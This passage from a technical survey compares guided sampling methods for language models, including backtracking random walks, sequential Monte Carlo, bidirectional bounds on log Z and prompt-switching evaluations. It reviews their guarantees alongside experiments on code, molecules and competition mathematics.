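Zhu and Lu also analyse a version that draws each step by rejection sampling and then estimates z from fresh draws. At every iteration it re-estimates z for both the current and the proposed text. The errors now change the acceptance probability, and each iteration adds error to the output distribution. To keep the sum below d, each estimate needs relative accuracy of about d/T, which raises the running time to order LT³/d², both up to logarithmic factors. For d = 0.01, the factor 1/d² is 10,000, whereas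 log(1/d) is less than 5.

The additive error comes from re-estimating W for the current text. If the sampler stored that text's estimates and reused them until the chain moved to a new text, the chain would have the correct long-run distribution, assuming the rejection sampler never fails. This is called the pseudo-marginal method, and it works because the stored draws are part of the chain's state and the product of independent, unbiased estimates is itself unbiased.

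### Deleting steps that were already written

Metropolis–Hastings throws away a complete text even if only one of its steps was bad. Value-guided sampling with backtracking (VGB), by Rohatgi and colleagues, can delete the last few steps and keep the rest.

VGB is a random walk on the tree of partial texts. With probability 1/2 it stays where it is, a standard device to ensure convergence. Otherwise, from an unfinished text s, it

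- deletes the last step with probability V̂(s)/(V̂(s) + z(s)), or
- appends the step u with probability p(u|s)V̂(su)/(V̂(s) + z(s)).

From the empty text it can only append, and from a finished text it can only delete.

Deletion is likely when a text's value is high but the values one step later are low. In the earlier example of lagging values, VGB picks every bit by a fair coin toss, as stepwise guided sampling does. But when it moves, it deletes a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability only 0.41, so it uses information that arrives one step late.

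#### Why finished texts have the right probabilities

We assign the link between a text s and its extension su the weight p(su)V̂(su). At s, the link to the shorter text has weight p(s)V̂(s), and the link to su has weight p(s)p(u|s)V̂(su). All these weights share the factor p(s), so VGB chooses among the links in proportion to their weights.

A walk of this kind spends time at each node in proportion to the total weight of its links. For an unfinished text s, that total is p(s)(V̂(s) + z(s)). A finished text x has only one link, with weight p(x)φ(x). The long-run distribution over finished texts is therefore exactly the target, whatever values V̂ assigns to unfinished texts. Like SMC, the sampler needs the exact φ.

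We can use the same weights to calculate the probability that the walk is at a finished text. With exact values, the links between each pair of consecutive lengths have total weight Z. There are T such pairs, and each link counts at both of its ends, so finished texts have a share of Z/(2TZ) = 1/(2T). For texts of 100 steps, the walk has a 0.5% probability of being at a finished text at a random moment late in the walk.

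#### Why the walk takes about T² steps

With exact values, z(s) = V̂(s), so each move from an unfinished, non-empty text is equally likely to add or delete a step. The text's length then follows a symmetric random walk, which takes T² moves on average to get from 0 to T. For T = 100 that is 10,000 moves, not counting iterations that leave the text unchanged, whereas stepwise guided sampling would produce an exact sample in 100 steps.

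Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if V̂ is within a factor 1+ε of V*, a walk of order T²(1+ε)⁴ log(1/d) steps, up to further logarithms, ends on a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε)T). When it does, the text's distribution is within d of the target. Repeating the walk until it ends on a finished text takes order T³ steps in total. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts reduces the total to order T².

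The walk generalises one that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for a uniform base distribution and a 0/1 weight. They used it to turn approximate counts of solutions into nearly uniform random solutions without the counting errors building up. A value function is the equivalent of those counts for a general base model.

If V̂ is accurate only on average over the target's openings, the guarantee is much weaker. The walk needs order T⁵(1+ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps, and the guarantee covers coverage instead of total variation distance. Except for a fraction δ of the target's probability, VGB gives each text at least δ/(48T(1+ε)²) of its target probability. For T = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, a text could still be about 58,000 times too rare. Golowich and colleagues show that plain SMC comes close to the target in total variation distance under the same average-case condition if C is bounded. Unlike the VGB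 guarantee, their result requires the exact φ.

### The same family tree in two orders

Backtracking and particle filtering look like different ideas, but Golowich and colleagues show that VGB is equivalent to a certain kind of particle filter. In this filter, each particle s independently has a random number of children D, with

P(D = k) = (1 − r)^k × r, where r = V̂(s)/(V̂(s) + z(s)).

Each child adds a step drawn from the guided proposal. The average number of children is (1 − r)/r = z(s)/V̂(s), which equals the weight of s in guided SMC.

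We can match this filter with the walk by adding an extra state above the empty text, so that the walk can also make a deletion move from the empty text. After VGB arrives at s from the shorter text, each move from s is a deletion with probability r, so the number of trips it makes to longer texts before deleting the last step of s has the same distribution as D. The walk therefore traces a random family tree one branch at a time, while the filter grows all the branches together. With matched random choices, N starting particles produce the same collection of partial texts as VGB does before it returns to the extra state for the Nth time.

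The filter also explains why the computation grows as T². With exact values, each particle has one child on average, but many have none, so a single starting particle has descendants of length T with probability 1/(T+1). The filter therefore needs about T starting particles to finish a text, and each contributes an average of one particle at every length, which makes about T² particles in total. Plain SMC avoids this extinction by keeping N particles at every length, but its shared divisor introduces bias.

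Golowich and colleagues suggest that the equivalence might let VGB run in parallel, but they do not know how widely such a simulation would be efficient.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table shows how the proven bounds on computation scale with T and the permitted distance d. It leaves out logarithms of T and factors that depend on L, C and the fixed error of V̂.

| Sampler | Work for one text | Parallelism | Main assumptions | Effect of a smaller d |
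|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SMC | T²/d, or T³/d² if V̂ is accurate only on average | All particles at once, T rounds | V̂ within a constant factor of V*, or bounded C and χ² | Particles grow as 1/d or 1/d² |
| SMC with restarts | T² | All particles at once, T rounds per run | V̂ within a constant factor of V*, a suitable cap | Logarithmic |
| SMC with rejection sampling | T³χ²/d², or T if V̂ is exact | All places at once, T rounds that wait for the slowest place | Bounded χ², known L | Particles grow as 1/d² |
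| Metropolis–Hastings | T³ | All candidates and proposals at once, T rounds | Bellman error of order 1/T | Logarithmic |
| VGB | T³, or T² if it waits longer at finished texts | Each move depends on the last | V̂ within a constant factor of V* | Logarithmic |

Metropolis–Hastings can generate its proposals in parallel because they don't depend on the current text. Only the quick accept-or-reject decisions have to be made one at a time.

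The assumptions behind these bounds matter as much as their powers of T. A constant-factor error in V̂ can make the Metropolis–Hastings bound exponential in T, but not the bounds for plain SMC, restarts or VGB. Zhu and Lu show that L⁶T(1+ε)⁶/(2d) particles are enough for plain SMC if V̂ is always within a factor 1+ε of V*. Their earlier bound, which assumed only that the Bellman error is bounded, contained (1+ε)^(6(T−1)).

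They also point out that when VGB's steps are sentences, it draws them by rejection sampling, which requires a known bound on how much the guided proposal can raise a step's probability. Their main Metropolis–Hastings sampler doesn't need this bound.

In theory, restarts look like the most practical correction for long texts and a moderately good V̂, because SMC already computes Ẑ and the method remains parallel. If a distance of 0.1 is acceptable, however, a logarithmic dependence on d brings little benefit, and the extra particles needed to stabilise Ẑ may add more computation than they save.

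### How VGB performs in experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained value functions. They changed the algorithm to stop as soon as it reached a finished text, which saves time but can bias the output. When a step had too many options to list, they used approximate rejection sampling.

Stopping early does little harm in the three-letter problem with the 10% error. Treating the tree as an electrical network gives the distribution of the first finished text. Under stepwise guided sampling, the excess probability of an a is about 0.024 at every position. Under the walk, it falls to roughly 0.024/(R+1) at a position followed by R more letters, because the walk usually revises early letters many times before it finishes. The total variation distance stays below 0.02 at every length instead of approaching 1.

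Rohatgi and colleagues ran the three-letter task with small networks trained on random completions, varying the text length and the amount of training data. VGB and stepwise guided sampling both used the exact φ at the last step, so every output was correct and only the distribution could be wrong. Over 10 repeats per setting, VGB had a lower KL divergence to the target, and its advantage grew with T. On the parity task, where values are hard to learn at some positions and easy at the next, VGB also found a correct text in less time.

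#### Bracket sequences

For a harder test, they trained a small transformer on balanced bracket sequences of length 32. Square brackets made up 80% of the training data and round ones 20%. The transformer completed typical prefixes almost perfectly but often failed on those with many round brackets.

The researchers compared VGB with two methods that draw several candidate blocks at a time, using one opening of 16 round brackets. One method keeps the block with the highest value, and the other chooses one by rejection sampling. They tried blocks of 1 to 16 brackets and 2 to 32 candidates, which let the baselines use as many base-model queries as VGB. No setting beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

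They then tested how closely the outputs matched the target on 12 unusual openings, using a simplified measure of distributional error. After the first few rounds of value training, VGB had a smaller error than stepwise guided sampling. It also needed fewer queries than rejection sampling of whole texts.

#### Python test cases

The most realistic task was to write a valid test case for a short Python function that appends an item to a list, using Qwen-2.5-0.5B as the base model. Each sampler produced 1,000 correct test cases for each of 20 random seeds.

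VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better than stepwise guided sampling did, with an average error of 69.8 against 92.2. The standard errors were 8.0 and 6.6, so the gap is a little over two standard errors of the difference. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that some lengths are harder to generate correctly than others, which would bias the stepwise sampler towards the easier ones.

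On the types of data in the test cases, stepwise guided sampling had a slightly lower error than VGB's 0.0172, but the difference was within the standard error. The share of distinct outputs was almost the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for the stepwise sampler.

VGB also produced more coherent text than token masking in a constrained-writing test. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these gains required extra computation. They compared VGB with simpler samplers on these tasks, so the results don't show whether it would beat SMC with the same amount of computation.

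## How can one tell which distribution was actually sampled?

Rohatgi and colleagues judged VGB's Python test cases by their lengths and data types, because nobody can compute the total variation distance for such texts. That would require the probability μ(x) that the sampler outputs each text x, which for SMC is a sum over every set of particles that could have led to x. Counting outputs can't estimate μ(x) either, since long texts almost never repeat. The distance also depends on the target's probabilities, which contain the unknown Z.

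Each SMC run produces an effective sample size (ESS) and an estimate Ẑ, but both can look normal when the sampler is missing half of the target.

### A healthy-looking run that misses half the target

Suppose the base model starts 99.9% of its texts with opening A and 0.1% with opening B. Finished texts have φ = 1 after A and φ = 999 after B. Each opening contributes 0.999 to Z, so Z = 1.998 and the target gives each opening probability 1/2. The learned value is 1 for every unfinished text, so it does not reflect the higher φ after B. The sampler is SMC with 32 particles. It uses the base model as its proposal and resamples only when the weights become uneven.

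| Particles that start with B | Probability | Final ESS | Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% | 32 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 1.06 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.06 | 63.4 |

In about 97% of runs, no particle starts with B and every weight stays at 1 throughout. The ESS is therefore at its maximum, although Ẑ is only about half of Z. Repeating the run is unlikely to reveal the problem, because there is a 73% chance that ten runs all give exactly Ẑ = 1. SMC outputs a text with opening B about 3% of the time instead of 50%, and the total variation distance between its output distribution and the target is 0.47.

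The ESS is highest in the runs that miss B and close to its minimum in the runs that find it. Ẑ is still unbiased, but its average depends on rare runs with very high values.

Zhao and colleagues encountered this when sampling from a small model trained on children's stories. They wanted stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic, and they added 10^-16 to φ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Importance sampling from the base model generally found no such story, so every text had the same tiny weight and the estimate of log Z was steady at about −36, roughly the logarithm of the added constant. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one such story, so the true log Z was probably around −12 or −13.

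### Bounding log Z from both sides

To remedy this, in 2024 Zhao and colleagues proposed estimating log Z in two ways, one that is too low on average and one that is too high. Their method builds on bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse and colleagues introduced in 2015.

The lower bound needs only ordinary runs. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log Ẑ is at most the logarithm of the average of Ẑ, which is log Z. In the example, the average of log Ẑ is 0.11 and log Z is 0.69, but one can't tell that 0.11 is too low without knowing Z.

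The upper bound needs exact samples from the target. Each sample x gets its own run, in which one particle is forced to follow x to the end. Huggins and Roy's formula uses the same kind of run, and in it μ(x)/π*(x) is the average of Z/Ẑ over runs with x as the forced path.

Multiply that formula by π*(x) and sum over all x. The probabilities μ(x) add up to at most 1, so when the seeds come from the target,

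E_seeded[1/Ẑ] ≤ 1/Z.

Applying the concavity argument to 1/Ẑ gives

E_seeded[log Ẑ] ≥ log Z.

In the example, half of the seeds start with B, and for those seeds Ẑ is at least 32.2. The average of log Ẑ over seeded runs is 1.80, so the true value of 0.69 lies between 0.11 and 1.80. Ten exact samples would all start with A only about once in a thousand attempts, so ten seeded runs would almost certainly reveal the missing half.

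#### From the gap to the KL divergence

The gap between the bounds also limits the error of the samples. Zhao and colleagues show this by comparing the probability of a complete record of a run, including all its particles and resampling choices, under the ordinary and seeded procedures.

For a single step the calculation is short. An ordinary run draws N texts from the proposal q and outputs text J with probability w_J/(w_1 + … + w_N). A seeded run picks a position J uniformly, puts an exact sample there, fills the other positions from q, and outputs the exact sample. The seeded probability of a record divided by its ordinary probability is

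(1/N) × [π*(x_J)/q(x_J)] × (w_1 + … + w_N)/w_J.

The weight w_J is Zπ*(x_J)/q(x_J), so the ratio equals Ẑ/Z. With more steps, the same cancellation happens at every resampling.

The KL divergence from the ordinary records to the seeded ones is therefore log Z minus the lower bound, and the divergence in the other direction is the upper bound minus log Z. The output text follows μ in ordinary runs and π* in seeded runs. Ignoring everything in the record except that text can't increase a KL divergence, so

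KL(μ‖π*) ≤ log Z − E[log Ẑ] and KL(π*‖μ) ≤ E_seeded[log Ẑ] − log Z.

Adding the two cancels log Z, so the sum of the two divergences is at most the gap between the bounds, which one can estimate without knowing Z. Each divergence is at least twice the squared total variation distance, so that distance is at most half the square root of the gap.

In the example, the gap is 1.69, and the two divergences are 0.56 and 1.07, which add up to 1.62. The total variation distance is guaranteed to be at most 0.65, and its true value is 0.47. With 10,000 particles, the bounds would be about 0.680 and 0.705, which guarantees a distance below 0.08.

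#### When the gap misleads

A large gap doesn't prove that the samples are bad. In the three-letter problem with exact values, 20 particles and T = 1,000, SMC's output is almost exactly right. Yet excluding the rare failed runs, log Ẑ averages about 13 below log Z in ordinary runs and about 13 above it in seeded ones. This gap of about 26 comes from random variation in how many particles avoid the letter c, which is independent of which permitted string SMC outputs. Including the failed runs makes the gap infinite, because log Ẑ is minus infinity in those runs and the exact lower bound is therefore minus infinity too.

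The gap can also be misleadingly small if the seeds are not exact samples. Suppose a developer has no exact samples for the two-opening problem and seeds the runs with SMC's own outputs. Only 3% of these seeds start with B, so the supposed upper bound falls from 1.80 to 0.21, which is below log Z. The measured gap is then 0.10, but it would be 1.69 with exact seeds.

### Where the exact samples come from

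The method is limited by its need for exact samples, since someone who could draw them easily wouldn't need SMC. These samples come from the same sources as the exact positive examples for contrastive twist learning. Rejection sampling is one such source, but it can be slow. Zhao and colleagues spent several hours collecting 2,000 exact samples for one toxicity task, and less than an hour for a task with one-star product reviews.

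For infilling, the task of writing a passage that leads into a given ending, exact samples take almost no compute to obtain. But there is only one per ending, and the base model generates the endings. A developer who cares about human-written endings still has to assume that SMC behaves similarly on them.

Researchers can therefore run the two-sided test on moderately hard problems and on simulated ones, but they usually have only the lower bound for the hardest targets, where errors are most likely.

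### What the bounds showed in 2024

In the experiment with the 99% toxicity threshold, each story had 10 new tokens. Zhao and colleagues ran each sampler 20 times for each number of particles, using a different exact sample for each seeded run. With the base model as proposal, importance sampling generally failed to sample the target distribution, while SMC with a learned value eventually brought the two bounds close together. The guided proposal brought them close with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling made no visible difference with the guided proposal, because the learned value already steered each draw.

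An estimate of log Z also makes it possible to evaluate any model q that can report the probability of its own texts, since

KL(q‖π*) = log Z − E_q[log(pφ/q)] and KL(π*‖q) = E_π*[log(pφ/q)] − log Z.

Zhao and colleagues used these formulas to compare ways of training a value function. They measured the guided proposal without resampling, alongside two methods that train a policy directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, minimises KL(q‖π*), while the distributional policy gradient minimises KL(π*‖q). Each cell gives KL(q‖π*), then KL(π*‖q).

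| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| One-step consistency | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
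| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

The toxic stories here had 20 new tokens, and φ was the classifier's probability of toxicity instead of a threshold. PPO had the lowest KL(q‖π*), which is the divergence it minimises, but contrastive learning and the distributional policy gradient had lower KL(π*‖q). KL(π*‖q) is large when q rarely produces some of the texts that are likely under π*, so measuring only KL(q‖π*) would have hidden this weakness of PPO.

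On infilling, the distributional policy gradient clearly performed best, probably because it could learn from exact samples. All six methods were still far from the target on this task, even though the passages were only 15 tokens long.

For the toxicity and review tasks, Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z as the midpoint of the two bounds, computed with 500 samples, and used the same estimate for all methods. An error in that estimate would raise one divergence and lower the other by the same amount for every method, so it wouldn't change the rankings.

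### Ranking samplers without knowing Z

One can therefore also compare samplers on the same problem without exact samples. In the formula for KL(q‖π*), only the average of log(pφ/q) depends on the sampler, and one can estimate it from the sampler's own texts. SMC's output probabilities are unknown, but its average log Ẑ is at most log Z − KL(μ‖π*), so a higher average gives a smaller upper bound on SMC's divergence from the target.

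Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of measurement to harder tasks in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. They derived estimators of the KL divergence from each method's output to the target, and used them on data-science code in Python, database queries, goal inference and molecule design. Within each problem, the methods that performed best also had outputs closer to the target.

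KL(q‖π*) penalises missing texts only lightly. In the earlier example, a sampler that never writes opening B but is otherwise perfect has KL(q‖π*) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. KL(π*‖q) is infinite for the same sampler, but estimating it requires samples from the target.

### Switching prompts to make the target known

Golowich and colleagues decided against using log Ẑ to measure error in their 2026 experiments. It gives only an upper bound on the divergence, which may be loose, and it doesn't cover methods such as best-of-N, which draws N texts and returns the highest-scoring one. They also expected 32 particles to be too few for SMC's output distribution to come close to the target. They therefore designed a task whose target is easy to sample and wanted a weaker measure of error that could still distinguish between imperfect samplers.

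In their prompt-switching task, the base model and the target are the same language model under two different prompts. Let M(x|c) be the probability that the model gives to text x after prompt c. With base prompt b and target prompt g, they set

φ(x) = M(x|g)/M(x|b).

Multiplying φ(x) by the base probability M(x|b) leaves M(x|g), so the target is the model's ordinary output under prompt g, and Z = 1. Averaging φ over the base model's completions of a partial text s gives the exact value, V*(s) = M(s|g)/M(s|b), which can be computed with two passes through the model. SMC isn't needed to sample this target, but the task lets researchers vary the quality of the value function independently of the distance between base and target.

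#### The log-probability discrepancy

Even here μ(x) is unknown, so Golowich and colleagues compare averages. For each token position, they take the model's log-probability for the token given one of the two prompts and the preceding text. They average this separately over SMC's outputs and over texts from the target, then take the absolute difference between the two averages. The log-probability discrepancy is the sum of these differences over all positions and both prompts.

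The discrepancy is zero if the two distributions are the same, so a large discrepancy is evidence of error. But it can also be zero when they differ. For example, suppose the model is equally likely to begin with either of two tokens under both prompts, and a sampler always picks the first. Both tokens have log-probability log(1/2), so the averages match at that position, even though the sampler never produces the texts that begin with the second token, which make up half of the target.

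#### Varying the value function

The first experiment tests whether a worse value function leads to a larger sampling error, as the chi-squared term in the bound for SMC predicts. Golowich and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with 32 particles and texts of 64 tokens. The prompts asked for a short story, such as one about a dragon negotiating peace with a human kingdom. The base and target prompts were identical, so a text drawn directly from the base model would be an exact sample, and all of SMC's error comes from weighting and resampling with a misleading V̂.

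To create such values, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate 50 variants of the prompt, each asking for the same story in a different style, for example as a news article. For variant c, the value of a partial text s of length t is

V̂(s) = [M(s|c)/M(s|g)]^(α(1 − t/T)).

Early in the text, this favours openings that suit the wrong style. The exponent falls to zero at the last token, where V̂ = φ = 1 for every text. α sets the strength of the distortion.

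The researchers ran SMC 200 times on each of the 50 instances and compared the discrepancy with KL(π*_t‖π_t), the divergence of the target's openings from SMC's intermediate target. The two had a correlation of 0.81 with α = 2 and the divergence measured at token 32. Results were similar for other sets of prompts, other token positions and α = 1.

Golowich and colleagues warn that their estimate of this divergence includes a noisy term, the logarithm of the intermediate normalising constant Z_t. They found similar results without it. At token 32 with α = 2, the exponent is 1, so the intermediate target is the model's output distribution under the style prompt and Z_t is 1. The noisy term should then be zero, and the main result doesn't depend on it.

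The measure of error is a greater concern. The two prompts are identical in this experiment, so the discrepancy checks the outputs against only one prompt. It detects whether SMC's stories have become more or less typical of that prompt, but it could miss many other changes.

#### Varying the distance between base and target

The second experiment keeps V̂ exact and varies how far the target is from the base model. The base prompt is for a plain story, and each of the 50 targets is for a different style. The texts have 32 tokens, and the sampler again uses 32 particles.

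The theorem uses the action-level coverage C, which is too large to be useful here, so Golowich and colleagues use KL(π*‖p)/T instead. This is the average log ratio of a token's probability under π* to its probability under p, taken over the tokens of texts drawn from π*. They again found a strong correlation with the discrepancy, and repeated the experiment on four more sets of prompts. Since V̂ is exact here, the result fits the earlier finding that SMC with the base model as proposal has an error even when the values are perfect.

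#### More particles and simpler methods

In a third experiment, Golowich and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of particles, N, from 2 to 128 on 50 combinations of base, target and style prompts with α = 1. They compared SMC with best-of-N and with sequential importance sampling, which updates the weights at each step but never resamples. Averaged over the 50 combinations, SMC had a smaller discrepancy than both, and its error fell as N grew.

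The win over importance sampling is more informative, because both methods converge to the target and differ in whether they resample. Best-of-N instead increasingly favours texts with extreme ratios between the two prompts as N grows, even if those texts are very rare under the target.

#### What KL can't stand in for

These experiments test the theorem only indirectly, because they measure the KL divergence, while the theorem's bound contains the chi-squared divergence. Estimating chi-squared means averaging the ratio V*/V̂, and Golowich and colleagues found that this ratio varied too much for a usable estimate. The KL divergence averages logarithms, which vary far less, but it is far less sensitive to rare, severe errors.

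Suppose an intermediate target gives 1% of the target's openings a millionth of the probability they should have and keeps the rest in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.13, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. Suppose instead that the target is split evenly between two openings and the intermediate target gives them about 74% and 26%. The KL divergence is again 0.13, but the chi-squared divergence is 0.29. For the same guarantee, the theorem's simpler form would require more than 7,000 times as many particles in the first case as in the second. The coverage version of the theorem is much less demanding in the first case, because the 1% can be counted as lost.

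The correlations therefore support the prediction that SMC's error grows with the error of the value function and with the distance between base and target. They don't test how many particles a given accuracy requires, since the bound is far above 1 for texts of this length with 32 particles.

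## Does more accurate sampling produce better answers?

The prompt-switching tests had no right or wrong answers, so they could show only whether SMC's outputs came closer to the target. Most developers care more about results, such as the share of problems solved. If φ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, every text from the target is correct, so a sampler at total variation distance d from the target gives a wrong answer with probability at most d. But a sampler can also be far from the target and always right, for instance by writing the same correct solution every time.

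### Competition mathematics

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied SMC with a learned value function to mathematics. They started from weighted majority voting, a common method that draws many complete solutions, scores each with a reward model and chooses the answer with the highest total score. They point out that this is importance sampling with the base model as the proposal, so it keeps using computation on solutions that went wrong early. Their sampler resamples partial solutions instead.

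Feng and colleagues also use the base model as the proposal, and show that V* is then not the best value function. Working backwards from the last step, they choose the values that minimise the variance of each step's weights, which are proportional to √V*. If one opening always succeeds and another succeeds 1% of the time, the first opening's value is 10 times the second's, instead of 100 times under V*. The weaker opening gets more particles than its share of the target because its outcomes vary more. On two mathematics benchmarks, using two fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters, the method consistently beat earlier ways of using a verifier.

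In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) used an existing process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, instead of training a value function. They compared a particle filter with best-of-N and with DVTS, a form of beam search that runs several separate search trees. Each method could generate 64 solutions per problem. They tested the methods on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME 2024, a US contest with 30 harder problems. Each cell gives the percentage correct on MATH500, then on AIME.

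| Base model | One greedy solution | Best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 / 0.0 | 46.6 / 3.3 | 52.8 / 6.6 | 59.6 / 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 / 6.6 | 58.6 / 10.0 | 65.7 / 13.3 | 74.4 / 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 / 10.0 | 82.6 / 13.3 | 83.4 / 16.6 | 85.4 / 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 / 16.6 | 83.0 / 20.0 | 85.4 / 20.0 | 87.0 / 23.3 |

The particle filter scored highest for every model on both tests. On MATH500, it beat DVTS by 7 to 9 points for the Llama models but only about 2 for the Qwen models. On AIME, it solved one or two more problems than DVTS. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the filter needed a budget of 8 to match DVTS with a budget of 128.

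These results show that resampling by score is a good way to search for solutions. They are weaker evidence about sampling from a tilted distribution, because the filter resamples in proportion to exp(r), where r is the current score, without dividing by the value of the previous step. Earlier scores therefore don't cancel, and the filter's target is the base distribution times the exponential of the sum of all the scores. A solution that scores 0.9 at 20 successive steps gets about 3,000 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 at those steps, even if both finish with the same score.

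In another test, on 100 MATH500 problems with the smaller Llama model, Puri and colleagues found that several separate filters of 16 particles did better overall than one large filter with the same budget. Splitting the budget makes sampling less accurate, since SMC's bias depends on the number of particles in each run and extra runs don't reduce it. But separate runs make sense for finding at least one correct solution, because a bad early choice in one run doesn't affect the others.

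Average scores can hide individual problems on which resampling lowers accuracy. Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with best-of-N problem by problem, using a Qwen2.5 model of about one billion parameters, the same reward model and N = 32. They ran each method 100 times on every MATH500 problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of these problems, and more accurate on most problems from AIME 2024 and 2025.

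In that comparison, SMC resampled after blocks of 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME. The researchers cut each block back to the last delimiter, such as a full stop or a new line, because the reward model often gave unreliable scores to text that broke off mid-sentence. Both methods returned the solution with the highest final score instead of a random one, so the comparison tested search as well as sampling.

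### Code, database queries and molecules

The best evidence that more accurate sampling can improve answers comes from tasks where a program can compute φ. Loula and colleagues tested four such tasks: translating a planning goal into a formal language, generating drug-like molecules, writing data-science code and writing database queries. They used 10 particles, with Llama 3 70B for the data-science code and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models for the other three tasks.

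A grammar mask blocked invalid tokens in every task except the data-science code, where the model rarely broke the grammar. Another check, which was too slow to run on the whole vocabulary, scored the partial text. It ran unfinished data-science programs on a test case and verified that the columns named in a query belonged to the query's tables.

Loula and colleagues added the parts of the algorithm one at a time. In the table below, "weights" means the correction for the mask's distortion. The molecule scores use a standard measure of drug-likeness, and the other scores are accuracies.

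| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data-science code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask, weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, weights, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask, slower check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, slower check, weights | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
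| Mask, slower check, weights, resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Adding weights to the mask modestly improved results for queries and molecules. With the slower check in place, adding weights improved only the results for queries. Adding resampling to the weights and slower check brought large gains for planning goals and molecules, a smaller gain for code, and none for queries.

Resampling only helps a small number of particles approximate the target, without changing the target itself, so those gains are evidence that more accurate sampling gave better answers. The earlier KL estimates also support this, although they rest on one representative problem per task. With 5 particles, SMC did at least as well as importance sampling with 50 on every task except planning goals.

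For molecules, resampling helped only when combined with the slower check. The grammar alone is probably a poor predictor of which partial molecules will turn out well.

Resampling also made the weights a better guide to which outputs to trust. Loula and colleagues grouped outputs with the same meaning, added up the weights in each group and compared the totals with the task scores. With resampling, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.83 for molecules and from 0.68 to 0.79 for planning goals.

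### A worse value function with better answers

On ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues found that a larger chi-squared divergence often went with higher accuracy, even though the SMC error bound grows with that divergence. They varied the reward model's temperature, with lower temperatures pushing the scores towards 0 or 1. For each setting, they estimated the divergence and measured how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct.

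They suspect that sharper scores are better at removing wrong partial solutions but also remove some correct ones. Losing a correct approach can make the chi-squared divergence enormous without reducing accuracy, because one correct approach is enough to solve the problem.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model opens with approach A or approach B, each with probability 0.1, and both always lead to the correct answer. A third opening has probability 0.8 and always leads to a wrong answer. The target is then split evenly between A and B. The reward model scores the three openings 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing its temperature by λ raises the odds behind each score to the power λ. If SMC samples the intermediate target accurately and no later score changes the weights, its outputs are:

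| λ | Approach A | Approach B | Wrong answer | Chi-squared divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 55% | 1.6 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | under 0.01% | 14 | 0.48 |

Increasing λ from 4 to 10 moves the outputs further from the target by both measures but removes nearly all the wrong answers. The theorem still holds because it concerns only the outputs' distance from the target, not whether the answers are correct. Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of such tasks should require only that the sampler cover some part of the target.

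Ten problems and one reward model are limited evidence. The benefit of sharpening also depends on the reward model ranking the openings correctly. If it gave the wrong opening 0.9 and both correct ones 0.4, raising λ from 1 to 10 would reduce the share of correct answers from 10% to 0.4%.

### Committing too early

Rankings are least reliable near the start of a solution, when there is little to judge. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a process reward model's scores for partial solutions of 1,000 tokens were consistently higher than the estimated chance that the finished solution would be correct.

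If every particle were overestimated equally, the error would cancel in resampling. But the weights also varied widely early in the run, so a few particles dominated resampling before the scores were very informative. On AIME 2025, a higher effective sample size (ESS) correlated with more correct answers. That could be partly because most particles do well on easy problems, so the effect of a remedy is better evidence.

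The remedy, which Giannone and colleagues call entropic annealing, flattens the weights when diversity is low. It applies during the first half of the T steps, whenever the ESS is at most half of N. At step t, the filter sets the resampling temperature to

(N/ESS) × (1 − t/T).

Within these limits, the temperature is never below 1, so the rule can only flatten the weights. With 32 particles and an ESS of 4 a quarter of the way through, the temperature is 6, and a weight ratio of 100 to 1 becomes about 2 to 1. Scores accumulate in this filter, as they do in Puri and colleagues' filter, so flattening permanently reduces the influence of early scores.

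An optional second part looks one step ahead. For each particle, it generates a trial next step, multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score, and then discards the step. This adapts the auxiliary particle filter of 1999.

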